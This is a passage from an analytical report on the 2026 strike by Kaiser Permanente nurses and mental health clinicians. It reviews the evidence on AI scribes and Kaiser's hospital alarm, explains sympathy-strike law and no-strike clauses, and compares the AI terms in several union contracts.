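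This is decent support for Kaiser's claim that scribes save clinicians time, though the savings are modest. Burnout seems to fall by more than the time saved would explain. Clinicians may find it easier to correct a draft than to write one, or to talk to a patient without typing. Nearly all of the ten participants interviewed after the Wisconsin trial said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the software. They had volunteered, so less enthusiastic colleagues could feel differently. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review covering 13 studies of scribes, rated the certainty of the evidence on time savings as low.

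Neither the UCLA nor the Wisconsin trial included psychologists or social workers. Therapists' notes are often short, so there may be less time to save.

Errors are common enough that clinicians can't safely skip the review. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians at UC Davis check 356 drafts:

| Problem | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
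| Left out something the physician would have included | 18% |
| Contained something nobody had said | 11.5% |
| Contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

In a separate group of 960 notes from the same pilot, physicians left 14.9 percent of the drafts unchanged. If they were as likely to leave a dangerous draft unchanged as any other, about 8 in every 1,000 notes would enter the record with a serious error. The real number is probably lower, because a physician who spots a serious error will normally fix it. But that depends on physicians reading each draft closely, and those with full schedules may not.

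Clinicians can also write better notes than AI scribes. When the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardized visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, blinded raters preferred the human notes in every case, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). However, the clinicians were working from a recording, with no patients waiting. Recorded harm from AI scribes is rare so far, and the UCLA trial reported one mild adverse event.

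### Kaiser's early-warning alarm

Kaiser's best evidence is older and concerns the Advance Alert Monitor, its alarm for hospital patients. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues published the main evaluation in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2020. Kaiser had introduced the alarm at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and February 2019, so the researchers could compare patients who set it off with similar patients at hospitals that didn't have it yet. The comparison covered almost 44,000 hospital stays. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, patients at hospitals where the alarm was running were 16 percent less likely to die within 30 days.

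This evidence is stronger than anything available on Kaiser's mental health triage because the researchers counted deaths. Kaiser's own researchers led the study, and it wasn't a randomized trial, but the gradual rollout makes it less likely that differences between hospitals alone explain the benefit.

The result also supports part of the nurses' argument. Kaiser tested the software together with remote nurses who reviewed each alert and rapid-response teams who acted on it. The study therefore can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of giving very sick patients extra attention from experienced staff, and it doesn't support using such an alarm with fewer nurses.

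Later research on an alarm from another company, Epic, was much less favorable. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported that Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67 percent of the patients who had it, while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospital stays. Kaiser's alarm is a different system, so this finding doesn't undermine the 2020 result, but it shows why one tool's success is little evidence that another will work, including the Epic acuity software that Kaiser's nurses distrust. The 2020 evaluation can't show whether the false alarms that nurses complained about in 2024 have made staff slower to respond.

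### Lost jobs, moved tasks and fuller schedules

Employment figures show little sign that AI is eliminating nurses' or therapists' jobs. In 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that between 2024 and 2034 the number of registered nurses would grow by 5 percent and the number of mental health and addiction counselors by 17 percent. AI has improved quickly since those forecasts, but they fit the trend at Kaiser, where both CNA's membership and the number of mental health clinicians had been growing.

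Job growth doesn't prove that AI has no effect on employment. An aging population needs more nurses, and demand for therapy is rising, so AI could reduce the number of clinicians each patient needs while total employment keeps going up. The lost jobs would be ones that employers never create, which are much harder to see than layoffs.

Clear cases of an employer dismissing nurses or therapists because of AI are hard to find. The scribe trials include one case of displaced work, which affected human scribes rather than clinicians. After UW Health in Wisconsin adopted Abridge, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes, typically people who write the notes remotely, fell from 250 to 35. Afshar and Baumann put the savings at $4.4 million but didn't say how many scribes lost their jobs.

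AI could also let each clinician see more patients. In the five-hospital study, clinicians who adopted AI scribes had half a visit more per week than the comparison group. They saved about 80 minutes of documentation over a five-day week. Half a visit would normally take far less time than that, so they must have spent most of the saved time on other things.

The typical clinician in the Wisconsin trial saw 50 patients a week, so an extra half a visit a week would be a gain of 1 percent. If all 2,400 of Kaiser's striking clinicians became 1 percent more productive, the gain would equal the work of 24 people. This is only an illustration, since therapists have longer appointments and different caseloads. It suggests that scribes alone gave Kaiser little reason to cut its staff, although an employer could gain more by deliberately filling the saved time with appointments.

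The union's case is strongest on the loss of tasks. Handing triage calls to operators and an online form can take work away from licensed clinicians without any layoffs or advanced AI. Kaiser's hiring figures don't disprove the complaint, because its total number of therapists could keep growing even as they lose this work.

### What data from Kaiser would answer the two questions

A small audit wouldn't settle whether the triage system is safe. In the example above, 11 of 10,000 patients were missed emergencies, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. An audit of 300 patients could find none, and the true rate could still be as high as 100 in 10,000.

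Kaiser would instead need to follow everyone it screened. For each route, it could publish how many of the patients it classified as non-urgent had a psychiatric emergency visit, an involuntary hold or a suicide attempt within 30 days. Comparing these figures with those from before 2024, when clinicians answered the phones, would show whether the change made things worse, if Kaiser adjusted for how ill the patients were. It would also have to count people who gave up before reaching a therapist, because they would not appear in intake records.

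Kaiser has done a similar study before. *Patient e-Visit Use and Outcomes for Common Symptoms* used Kaiser's Northern California records to study e-visits for five complaints, including sore throats and urinary tract infections, in which a physician reviewed each patient's answers and replied within two hours. Kaiser could run the same kind of study on the mental health e-visit and test a version in which a clinician reviews every form.

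The useful figures for the scribe would be how often therapists find serious errors in its drafts, how many drafts they file unchanged, and whether they have more appointments after they start using it. For the hospital alarm, Kaiser could publish how many alerts nurses handle for each patient who really is deteriorating, and how many deteriorating patients never set it off.

Headcount is too crude a measure of AI's effect on jobs. Kaiser could report paid hours for each type of clinician per 1,000 members, separately for its own staff and its contractors, as well as each therapist's caseload. For triage, it could report the hours worked by licensed clinicians and by operators in each year since 2023. For hospital nurses, the best comparison would be nursing hours per patient before and after Kaiser introduced the Epic software, among patients who were equally ill by a measure that the software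 didn't produce.

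## How nurses with a contract in force could strike

CNA's contract with Kaiser had more than five months left when the nurses walked out. They had ratified the four-year agreement in December 2022, according to National Nurses United, and it expired on August 31, 2026. Union contracts in the United States usually include a no-strike clause, a promise not to strike while the contract is in force, and CNA's contracts with Kaiser had included one since at least 2011.

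The nurses could strike with a contract in force because federal law protects strikes in support of other workers, and a union gives up that protection only if it has clearly agreed to. Federal courts in California don't treat a general promise not to strike as clear agreement to give up sympathy strikes.

### The right to strike in sympathy

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions in private workplaces, gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection." Courts have long read those words to cover sympathy strikes. In *Children's Hospital Medical Center of Northern California v. California Nurses Association*, Judge Reinhardt (2002) wrote that in the usual sympathy strike, workers in one bargaining unit (the group a union bargains for) support strikers in another unit at the same workplace. Kaiser's nurses and clinicians fit that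 description, since they have different unions but the same employer.

The right to strike in sympathy belongs to the employees, and the union exercises it on their behalf. In the *Children's Hospital* case, the hospital argued that CNA had used a separate right of its own, because it hadn't polled its members before giving notice of a strike. Reinhardt rejected this distinction and noted that the law doesn't require a vote. In 2026, a CNA board member said that nurses had decided to strike, but the union didn't mention a ballot in its announcement.

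### When a no-strike clause takes the right away

A union can waive its members' right to strike in sympathy, but the waiver must be "clear and unmistakable," a standard from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1983). The case began in 1977, when electrical workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear site refused to cross another union's picket line despite the no-strike clause in their own contract. The company suspended them for 5 to 10 days, and suspended two local union officials for 25 days because they hadn't tried to end the stoppage by crossing the line themselves.

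The Court held that the company couldn't punish union officials more harshly than other members, because the union had never clearly agreed to give them a special duty to end stoppages. The ordinary members' suspensions were not at issue, so the case left room for disagreement about whether a general ban on strikes covers sympathy strikes when it doesn't mention them.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) sided with employers on that question in 1985, in a case about Indianapolis Power and Light. The company's contract, which IBEW Local 1245's *Union Attys Memo* (1985) quotes, barred employees from taking part in any strike, picketing, slow-down or other curtailment of work. Under the board's older rule, such a clause didn't cover sympathy strikes unless other evidence clearly showed that the parties meant it to. In this case, the board adopted the presumption that such a clause did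 cover them.

A federal appeals court sent the case back, and in 1988 the board softened its position, saying that evidence of the parties' intent could overcome the presumption. The company and the union had only agreed to disagree about sympathy strikes, which the board said was not a waiver. Another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, reviewed that decision in 1990 and questioned how the board could presume a waiver that had to be unmistakable. In practice, it said, the employer has to prove that both sides meant to include sympathy strikes in the waiver.

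The Ninth Circuit adopted this reasoning in *Children's Hospital*, which CNA won. *Sympathy Strikes & the Law* (2008), a Labor Notes guide for union members, notes that the court covers nine western states, including California. Nurses elsewhere with the same contract wording could be less protected.

The dispute in *Children's Hospital* closely resembled the one at Kaiser. In August 1998, x-ray technologists at the Oakland hospital were preparing to strike, and CNA, which represented about 650 nurses there, gave notice of a 24-hour sympathy strike. The hospital cancelled some surgeries, transferred patients and stopped taking new ones. The technologists never went on strike, so the nurses didn't either. The hospital sued CNA anyway to recover what it had spent on preparations.

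The hospital's past conduct greatly weakened its case. In 1987 it had proposed a new sentence banning sympathy strikes and offered to accept one of CNA's proposals in return, but CNA refused. Reinhardt reasoned that the hospital would hardly have offered a concession for a ban it already had. The hospital also hadn't disciplined nurses who refused to cross another union's picket line in 1979, or raised a legal objection when CNA gave notice of a sympathy strike in 1983.

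### The clause in CNA's contract with Kaiser

The no-strike clause in Kaiser's contract with CNA became the subject of a lawsuit after the nurses struck in sympathy with NUHW in September 2011. Courthouse News' *Kaiser Can Sue Nurses Over Sympathy Strike* quoted the clause as ruling out "strikes, lockouts, or other stoppages or interruptions of work" while the agreement lasted. Like the clause in *Children's Hospital*, it is general and does not mention sympathy strikes.

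The wording comes from a contract that took effect on September 1, 2011, but the nurses were working under a later one in 2026. An explicit ban on sympathy strikes in the later contract would have changed whether they could strike. The contract probably had no such ban, since CNA openly called a sympathy strike under it, and Kaiser's published objections were about patients and bargaining, not a breach of contract.

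In 2011, by contrast, Kaiser accused CNA of breaching its contract. Kaiser filed a grievance on October 18, and CNA rejected it on November 7, according to California Healthline's *Kaiser Sues Calif. Nurses Union, Claiming Recent Strike Violated Contract*. CNA said that only the union could file a grievance and that the clause didn't apply to a sympathy strike. Kaiser then asked a federal court to order CNA into arbitration. It also alleged that the sympathy was a ruse and that the nurses had really been striking for themselves.

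Judge Samuel Conti let the lawsuit go ahead. He called the contract "at least ambiguous" about whether Kaiser could take a dispute to arbitration, but he did not decide whether the clause covered sympathy strikes or whether this had been one. Courthouse News reported that the two sides later agreed to let an arbitrator rule on the alleged breach and that Conti dismissed the suit, but it did not give the arbitrator's decision. A clear loss for CNA seems unlikely, because the union gave notice of more sympathy strikes at Kaiser in 2018 and 2021, although the parties could have rewritten the clause in between.

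If the wording stayed the same, the Ninth Circuit's test favors the nurses. Kaiser would have to show that both sides meant the general language to ban sympathy strikes. It could point to its 2011 objection, but CNA rejected Kaiser's reading at the time. That looks like the kind of disagreement the NLRB refused to treat as a waiver in 1988.

The nurses still faced some risk, because an arbitrator might make the final decision. Arbitrators interpret the particular contract in front of them, and courts seldom overturn their decisions. Kaiser was still pursuing such claims long after 2011. Brill (2023) reported in *Union Must Face Kaiser's Sympathy Strike Claim In Arbitration* that a federal judge had ordered arbitration of Kaiser's dispute with a local of the Office and Professional Employees International Union over a one-day sympathy strike. That union had its own contract, so a ruling against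 it wouldn't necessarily have applied to CNA.

### The ten-day notice

Under Section 8(g) of the National Labor Relations Act, even a union with a clear right to strike must give a hospital ten days' written notice and also notify the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a government agency that helps settle labor disputes. The rule covers picketing and joint refusals to work as well as full walkouts. The Ninth Circuit (2009) upheld the NLRB's decision to apply the rule to a union of hospital housekeepers and linen aides who had collectively refused overtime.

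The latest time to give ten days' notice of a strike starting at 6 a.m. on Wednesday, March 18, was 6 a.m. on Sunday, March 8. Clocks had already gone forward at 2 a.m. that Sunday, so the interval was exactly 240 hours.

A careful union would give notice earlier than the deadline. In 2018, Kaiser Permanente received NUHW's notice on Thursday, November 29, for a strike starting at 6 a.m. on Monday, December 10, which left ten full calendar days in between. The same spacing in 2026 would have required notice by Saturday, March 7. Kaiser had NUHW's notice by March 4, early enough to meet either deadline.

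CNA had to give its own notice because each union that calls a strike must do so. Kaiser had to receive that notice by March 8, eight days before the union's public announcement on March 16.

Individual nurses didn't have to notify Kaiser, because the law puts that duty on unions, as NUHW explained to Kaiser workers in 2018. When CNA called a sympathy strike in November 2021, it told nurses they didn't need to call in, because the union's notice covered them. Those instructions, which appear in the Napa-Solano Central Labor Council's *CNA Sympathy Strike with Local 39* (2021), explain that the ten-day notice period gives the medical center time to divert patients and stop admissions. CNA also planned a task force of picketing nurses who could go back inside to give emergency care if they judged it necessary.

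### What the clinicians' charge changed

The clinicians' contract had expired in September 2025, so its no-strike clause no longer barred them from striking, and they didn't need the sympathy-strike rules. Calling their walkout an unfair labor practice strike mattered instead for their right to return to their jobs.

An employer can't fire workers for a lawful strike over pay, but it can hire permanent replacements and make the strikers wait for openings. Workers who strike over an unfair labor practice are entitled to their jobs back when they offer to return, even if the employer has to let replacements go. They get this protection only if the employer actually committed an unfair labor practice that helped cause the strike. No ruling is known on NUHW's charge over triage, so the clinicians' claim to the stronger protection remained untested. The protection also mattered less in a one-day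 strike, because Kaiser had little reason to hire permanent replacements for people who would be back the next morning.

National Nurses United called the nurses' action a sympathy strike, which is more accurate than the "sympathy unfair labor practice strike" label used in some accounts. The unfair labor practice charge was NUHW's and concerned the clinicians' work, and CNA's announcement didn't accuse Kaiser of an unfair labor practice against nurses. The longer label makes sense only as shorthand for a sympathy strike in support of an unfair labor practice strike.

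NUHW's charge may have helped the nurses slightly. Workers who join an unfair labor practice strike at their own employer can argue that they share the original strikers' protection against permanent replacement. In *Mastro Plastics* (1956), the Supreme Court held that an ordinary no-strike clause did not bar a strike against the employer's own unfair labor practices. But if CNA's no-strike clause didn't cover sympathy strikes, the nurses didn't need that exception and could have walked out even if the clinicians had been striking only over pay.

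The nurses' own concerns about AI could have weakened their legal position. Reinhardt described sympathy strikers as having no primary objective of their own. If CNA had struck to win AI terms for nurses, Kaiser could have called it an ordinary strike in breach of contract, much as it did with the "ruse" claim in 2011. Kaiser could have cited CNA's announcement, which called AI a key concern for Kaiser nurses too. But the announcement contained no contract demand on the nurses' behalf, and the main strike was plainly real.

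### What a nurse risked

The most certain cost was a day's pay. Kaiser says these nurses typically earn more than $100 an hour, so missing an eight-hour shift would cost over $800 before tax and a 12-hour shift over $1,200. Nurses who weren't scheduled to work lost no pay. Kaiser has used this cost to discourage sympathy strikes. In *The following message about sympathy strike notices*, from November 2021, it told employees that their unions were asking them to give up pay to support engineers who were already among the best compensated in the country.

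Kaiser could also bring in temporary replacements for the day. The nurses faced only a remote risk of permanent replacement, for the same reason as the clinicians.

Whether management could discipline nurses for striking is harder to assess. CNA told nurses in 2021 that management could not discipline or fire them for striking in sympathy. In January 2026, UNAC/UHCP's *FAQ* (2026) also told that union's members that federal law protected them, including new hires, employees on probation and those on work visas. But those workers were preparing for their own unfair labor practice strike, not a sympathy strike under a contract in force. The NLRB's *Important information about strikes* is more cautious, warning that a no-strike clause or the lack of a proper ten-day notice can remove the protection, and that each case depends on its facts.

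Employers have punished sympathy strikers before, as in the suspensions at Three Mile Island. Chevron also suspended union members for one day after they struck in sympathy, according to a 1988 Ninth Circuit opinion by Judge Hug. Kaiser's nurses probably faced little risk of discipline, given the *Children's Hospital* ruling and Kaiser's own record. Before the 2021 strike, Kaiser nursing executives Williamson and Hill wrote in *A message to our nurses*, "We respect your right to participate in a protected strike." Because the statement covered only a "protected" strike, Kaiser could still argue that a particular strike didn't qualify. When Kaiser made that argument in 2011, it sued the union. CNA therefore risked a claim for breach of contract even if Kaiser disciplined none of its members.

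Night-shift nurses also worried that a strike starting at 6 a.m. could begin while they were still caring for patients. In 2021, CNA instructed nurses in that position to hand their patients over to a replacement or, if nobody came, to a manager.

### Earlier joint strikes at Kaiser

CNA had called or given notice of sympathy strikes at Kaiser at least four times before 2026, and none of those disputes was mainly about AI.

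| Date | Union CNA supported | Main issues |
|---|---|---|
| September 22–23, 2011 | NUHW | Contract talks for workers who had recently joined NUHW |
| January 31, 2012 | NUHW | Pensions, health benefits and staffing |
| December 10–15, 2018 (notice given) | NUHW | Too few therapists and long waits between appointments |
| November 19, 2021 | Local 39 | Engineers' pay |
| March 18, 2026 | NUHW | Mental health triage, time for patient care, job security and AI |

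California Healthline reported that as many as 17,000 Kaiser nurses took part in the 2011 strike. Nurses at Sutter Health and Children's Hospital Oakland also walked out that day.

Kaiser had accused CNA of breaking its contract, but the union struck again four months later, in January 2012. The fullest account of that strike is *Three Kaiser Unions Walk Out Again in California While SEIU Stays Put* by Early, a labor journalist and former union organizer who clearly favored the strikers. NUHW was bargaining for about 4,000 mental health professionals, optical workers and Southern California nurses, and said that Kaiser wanted to end their traditional pensions. CNA's 17,000 Kaiser nurses and 650 of Local 39's engineers joined the strike, although the nurses' contract ran until 2014.

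Clinicians in 2026 would recognize many of the complaints from 2012. Two months before that year's strike, NUHW had published a report accusing Kaiser of failing to treat mental health patients on time. A CNA leader also criticized Kaiser for refusing to negotiate adequate mental health staffing. The nurses had a stake in the pension fight too, because if one union made concessions, Kaiser could open negotiations with the next by demanding the same ones. Larry Parker, an NUHW member who had worked at Kaiser for 28 years, told Early that the company would try the same thing with everyone else.

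Kaiser's largest union, SEIU-UHW, did not strike in sympathy in 2012. A board member told colleagues that their contract had a no-strike clause and that "this is not our fight." But in 2018, NUHW told SEIU-UHW members that their clause didn't mention sympathy strikes and that Kaiser would have trouble proving it covered them. Rivalry between the two unions probably influenced SEIU-UHW's decision more than the clause did. NUHW's founders had led SEIU-UHW until the national union removed them in 2009, and the two unions were competing to represent about 43,000 Kaiser workers. By November 2021, SEIU-UHW was calling its own members to strike in sympathy with the engineers.

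NUHW affiliated with CNA in January 2013, before a second election against SEIU-UHW, which it lost. The affiliation later ended, but the two unions kept supporting each other's strikes. By December 2018 they were again giving Kaiser separate notices, this time over a dispute in which NUHW said some patients waited one to two months between therapy appointments.

The November 2021 strike is the most useful comparison for judging how much AI mattered. CNA called a 24-hour nurses' strike in support of engineers whose work has little in common with nursing. Williamson and Hill told the nurses that the engineers wanted bigger raises than CNA had agreed to in 2019. CNA kept to its plan even after Kaiser had reached tentative agreements with several other unions. Its nurses evidently didn't need a shared workplace complaint to strike in sympathy, so CNA might well have supported the clinicians in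 2026 without any dispute over AI.

AI gave the nurses a more direct stake in the outcome than the engineers' pay had. Pensions had given them a similar stake in 2012, but AI also affected how both groups assess patients and how much authority they have over care. The issue was more pressing because CNA was due to start bargaining over its own contract less than four months after the strike.

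## What AI terms each union bargained for

AI has come up in at least five sets of contract talks at Kaiser since 2024. Unions with a common plan would probably ask the same employer for similar terms, so comparing the talks helps show how far the unions worked together. CNA and NUHW struck together for a day, but there is no sign that they presented Kaiser with a joint demand on AI. The unions that coordinated most closely were members of the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which did not take part in the March 18 strike.

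The strength of a clause depends on what it requires the employer to do. A statement of purpose describes what technology is for and may require nothing specific. A notice clause requires the employer to tell the union about a new tool, and a duty to bargain also requires it to negotiate. A limit on layoffs protects jobs whether or not AI is the cause. All of these are stronger if the union can take a dispute to an arbitrator.

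| Contract | AI wording | Notice or bargaining | Limit on layoffs | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUHW, Southern California, 2025 | Technology is "not to replace but to assist" | Not known | None in the quoted words | Probably available, but would depend on the meaning of "replace" |
| Alliance, agreed in August 2025 and ratified in 2026 | AI will "complement clinical judgment" | Notice of new AI that monitors productivity or performance | Nothing new, but refers to existing job-security terms | Disputes over notice go through local contracts |
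| UFCW, March 2026 | Safeguards against the impact of AI, exact wording not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| NUHW, Northern California, November 2026 | "A.I. protections," exact wording not known | Not known | Kaiser dropped its layoff demands, according to NUHW | Not known |
| CNA, Northern California, expired August 31, 2026 | Technology does not interfere with nurses' judgment or replace them, according to Kaiser | Notice of new technology | Not known | Probably available while the contract was in force |

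### NUHW in Southern California

The northern clinicians spent much of 2026 asking for a sentence on AI that their colleagues already had in the Southern California contract. That contract ended a 196-day strike and runs until 2028. NUHW says members approved it by 1,937 votes to 31.

NUHW's *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify Four-Year Contract* names time for patient care duties, wages and pensions as the three core issues in that strike. It mentions gains as small as an extra 50 cents an hour for staff who speak a second language, but it doesn't mention AI. The union may have thought the sentence on AI unimportant, or Kaiser may have accepted it without much of a fight.

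On its own, the sentence states a purpose. It doesn't require Kaiser to announce a new tool, and it doesn't stop Kaiser from sending patients to an outside company that uses its own software. An arbitrator could probably still apply it. If Kaiser laid off therapists at a clinic soon after introducing a chatbot there, NUHW could argue that the chatbot had replaced them, but it would have to show that the technology caused the layoffs, not a tighter budget or fewer patients. NUHW isn't known to have brought such a case.

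### The Alliance agreement

Only the Alliance's AI terms are available in full. Researchers watched the Alliance and Kaiser negotiate them, and *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes the talks. Both sides began preparing in 2024. In February 2025, about 300 Alliance leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders met at a joint conference. Some feared that AI would take jobs, while others were already using it in their work. A subgroup then spent more than 150 hours on AI, using interest-based bargaining, in which the two sides explain what they need and why instead of defending fixed positions.

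Kaiser and the Alliance agreed on the AI article on August 22, 2025, five months before UNAC/UHCP's four-week strike, so the strike can't have produced the AI terms. It may have delayed their taking effect, because they depended on a wider contract that members didn't ratify until 2026.

*AI and Technology* (2025), by Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, begins with shared values. AI is to complement clinical judgment, "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate." The phrase "as appropriate" weakens the promise because it doesn't settle who decides when human involvement is appropriate.

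The article's firmest duty is that Kaiser must inform the union of any new AI technology it will use to monitor productivity or performance. That would cover a program like the one that rated the tone of CNA's advice nurses. But the article sets no deadline for the notice, doesn't require the union's consent, and doesn't extend this duty to AI used on patients. It also bars the unions from taking a dispute over notice through the national agreement's procedures, so they have to use their local contracts. There are 52 of these, covering more than 61,000 employees, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026), so the same failure to give notice could have different outcomes under different contracts.

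The unions probably gave ground on AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline. A drafting note in the text shows that the negotiators took these subjects out of the passage on the ethical use of AI and agreed that a new task force may discuss them. Kochan and colleagues report that labor's representatives particularly wanted openness about AI in human resources. The unions got notice of new monitoring tools and can raise other uses of AI in human resources with the task force.

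The task force has ten members, five from each side. It deals mainly with projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets. It can learn about planned systems, bring in experts and make recommendations, but the agreement doesn't let it delay or veto a system. Local unions keep any existing rights to notice and bargaining.

The agreement also gives a role to Kaiser's more than 3,500 unit-based teams, in which frontline workers and managers from one department meet regularly to improve how they work. The teams will get training in innovation, and a database of their projects will expand to include ideas for new technology. For example, a radiology team could propose software for a problem it has noticed, and teams in other regions could find the idea.

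The AI article adds no new limit on layoffs. It refers instead to existing terms, including an Employment Income Security Agreement.

The subgroup's hardest argument was over when to involve workers. The unions wanted to take part from the start, when Kaiser is still defining a problem and comparing solutions. Management doubted this was feasible, because some plans are confidential and many parts of Kaiser make their own technology decisions. Under the final text, employees' input "will be incorporated" into the life of a technology, which "may include" identifying the problem and designing the solution. The unions can cite that wording when they ask for an early say, but it doesn't guarantee them one.

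### How far to trust the MIT study

Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, and in places they describe it as stronger than it is. They write that the task force will include people with direct authority over technology investments, but the agreement states only an "intent" to include senior leaders and executives with experience in technology. Later in their summary, they list getting the right executives onto the task force as a decision still to be made.

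In the fall of 2024, Kochan presented the Alliance's leaders, and then a joint committee of the two sides, with a framework for involving workers in AI decisions. It covered identifying problems, designing systems, training workers and helping those whose jobs change. The agreement follows the first three closely, so the study partly assesses his own idea. That is a reason for more caution about its praise for the result, though it doesn't make its account of the talks unreliable.

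The study appeared in July 2026, too early to show whether the agreement works. Kaiser and the Alliance had promised to set up the task force within 120 days of ratification. Depending on which ratification date counts, the deadline fell between mid-July and mid-August. The study listed decisions that Kaiser and the Alliance still needed to make before the launch.

### The UFCW contracts

Eleven Southern California locals of the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) ratified contracts with Kaiser in March 2026, after a three-day strike earlier that year. The contracts cover more than 4,000 pharmacy workers, lab technicians and others, and run through March 2030. MyNewsLA reported that the contracts include language to safeguard against the impact of AI but didn't quote that language, so its strength is unknown.

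The general raise was 21.5 percent over four years, the same as in the Alliance contracts. Kaiser may have used a common pattern for AI too, but the matching raise is weak evidence of that.

### NUHW's settlement in Northern California

NUHW announced around the second week of November 2026 that its northern members had ratified a four-year contract. According to NUHW's *News & Updates*, Kaiser had dropped demands that could have led to layoffs, outsourcing of care and the replacement of therapists with AI. The union also said the contract includes "A.I. protections," but its summaries don't give their wording or the vote count. No account of the settlement from Kaiser is known.

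These claims describe two different kinds of result. When an employer drops a demand, the old terms normally stay in place. Kaiser had said that its contracts had contained layoff language for decades, so it may still be able to lay off therapists under the old procedures. "Protections" suggests something more, but the word could describe several quite different clauses:

- The Southern California sentence would give the northern clinicians what they had asked for.
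- Kaiser's earlier wording, that technology "is intended to support clinicians," would give them very little.
- A committee like the one Kaiser offered in June would give them a hearing but no veto.
- A ban on AI-related layoffs would be the strongest, but NUHW would probably have announced it in those words.

NUHW's claim about the dropped demands is believable because it is specific and 2,400 members could check it against the text they were voting on, though the union had an interest in presenting the contract as a victory. The contract's effect on the triage system is less clear, because a contract that protects therapists' jobs could leave the operators and the e-visit unchanged.

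The pay in the final contract isn't known either. In July, Kaiser Permanente offered raises totaling 17.5 percent (*An update on contract negotiations*, 2026), less than the Alliance and UFCW received. Members would get 5 percent on ratification, 4.5 percent in October 2026 if they had ratified by then, and 4 percent in each of the next two years. Kaiser said none of the raises would be retroactive.

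### The nurses' own contract

CNA members' contract already included terms on technology when they struck in March, and Kaiser Permanente has offered to share the text. Members ratified the contract within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the negotiators were probably not thinking of AI scribes or chatbots, though broad wording could still cover them.

Arbitration under this contract can resolve disputes in the nurses' favor, as it did in a case over unpaid wages, KQED reported in October 2026. Kaiser had underpaid some nurses from at least 2021, after it changed its payroll system. Kaiser said it disagreed with the union's description of the case but would honor the arbitrator's decision.

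The same case shows the limits of relying on an arbitrator for AI disputes. The case took years, and software can change several times in that period. Underpayment is also easy to define, because an arbitrator can compare the wage in the contract with the nurse's payslip. It would be much harder to decide whether an acuity score had "interfered" with a nurse's judgment.

Kaiser Permanente and CNA began talks on a new contract on July 7, 2026, met five times that month, and scheduled six more sessions for August. Kaiser's list of the July topics did not include AI, but CNA may have raised it later, or Kaiser may have omitted it from the list.

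The contract expired on August 31 with no replacement. The next day, nurses picketed across California over short staffing and AI protections (Vinasco, 2026, *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns*). They called it an informational picket, meaning a demonstration without a work stoppage. KQED described dozens of nurses outside Kaiser's Oakland hospital demanding better staffing and limits on AI. CNA's published statements about the pickets don't include a proposed clause, so it is hard to say what the union wanted beyond the principles Kaiser says are already in place. The seven principles of 2024 suggest it may have wanted a right to bargain before Kaiser chooses a system.

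CNA was negotiating separately for nurses at Kaiser's Los Angeles Medical Center. In July, Kaiser Permanente (2026) told them that their contract was due to expire on September 30.

No agreement for the Northern California nurses is known as of early December 2026. Unless the two sides extended the old contract, the nurses can now strike over their own demands, as the clinicians could in March. Once a contract expires, federal law generally requires the employer to keep existing working conditions in place during bargaining, but the employer's duty to arbitrate new disputes usually ends. If Kaiser introduced a new AI tool now, CNA might have to go to the labor board instead of an arbitrator.

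### Support for the nurses and joint work on AI

There is no sign that NUHW's clinicians have gone on strike for the nurses in return. They have had no occasion to, because the September action was a picket and CNA has not called a strike since. Individual clinicians may have joined the picket lines, but the available reports don't mention any. None of the November headlines in NUHW's news feed is about the nurses' talks, though they do include a gala protest in Milwaukee.

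If CNA calls a strike, the two unions' legal positions will be the reverse of what they were in March, when the nurses had a contract in force and the clinicians didn't. The clinicians now have a new contract, which probably contains a no-strike clause. The wording of that clause would determine whether they could strike in sympathy with the nurses.

The two bills that NUHW sponsored in the California legislature in 2025 show no sign of coordination with CNA. NUHW doesn't name CNA as a partner in either, and neither was about AI. AB 1429 would have made it easier for Kaiser patients to recover what they spent on outside mental health care, and SB 747 was meant to expose differences in pay between mental health workers and comparable medical staff.

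The two unions mostly worked separately on AI. National Nurses United wrote its bill of rights for nurses and patients, while NUHW filed its own complaints with regulators. Both had reason to want the 2026 state bill that would require health care employers to list their automated systems each year, but there is no evidence that they sponsored it together. They may have supported some of the same bills, which takes far less planning than drafting one.

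The unions could also have their contracts expire together, which would let them strike at the same time without relying on sympathy-strike law. The UNAC/UHCP contracts end on September 30, 2029. If NUHW kept the pay schedule in Kaiser's July offer, its northern contract would probably end that autumn too. This could easily be a coincidence, because many of Kaiser's contracts end in August or September. NUHW's southern contract ends in 2028, so even its own two groups of clinicians don't appear to be on the same schedule.

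Only the Alliance's unions clearly bargained over AI as a bloc. Kochan and colleagues think no single union could have obtained the same result alone. The clearest sign of a common plan across the separate talks comes from Kaiser. In June 2026 it offered NUHW an advisory committee that looks a lot like the task force the Alliance had accepted, but NUHW turned it down.

### The case for joint committees

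The strongest reason to work through a committee is that it can reach a decision before Kaiser buys anything. By the time nurses find a tool on the ward, Kaiser may have signed a contract and trained the staff. A union representative who hears about a project a year earlier can ask what problem it solves and who will check its output. CNA has had to ask its members to report new tools they come across, so early notice alone would be valuable.

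Committees can also deal with details that are hard to write into a contract. A clause can't cover every alarm threshold or message-sorting rule, and it may be out of date after the next software update. A department team can test a tool for a month and report that it sends urgent messages to the wrong place. Kaiser and the Alliance's unions have worked together on electronic records for more than 20 years. Both sides have a reason to make the arrangement work, and for management, finding a flaw early is cheaper than replacing a failed system.

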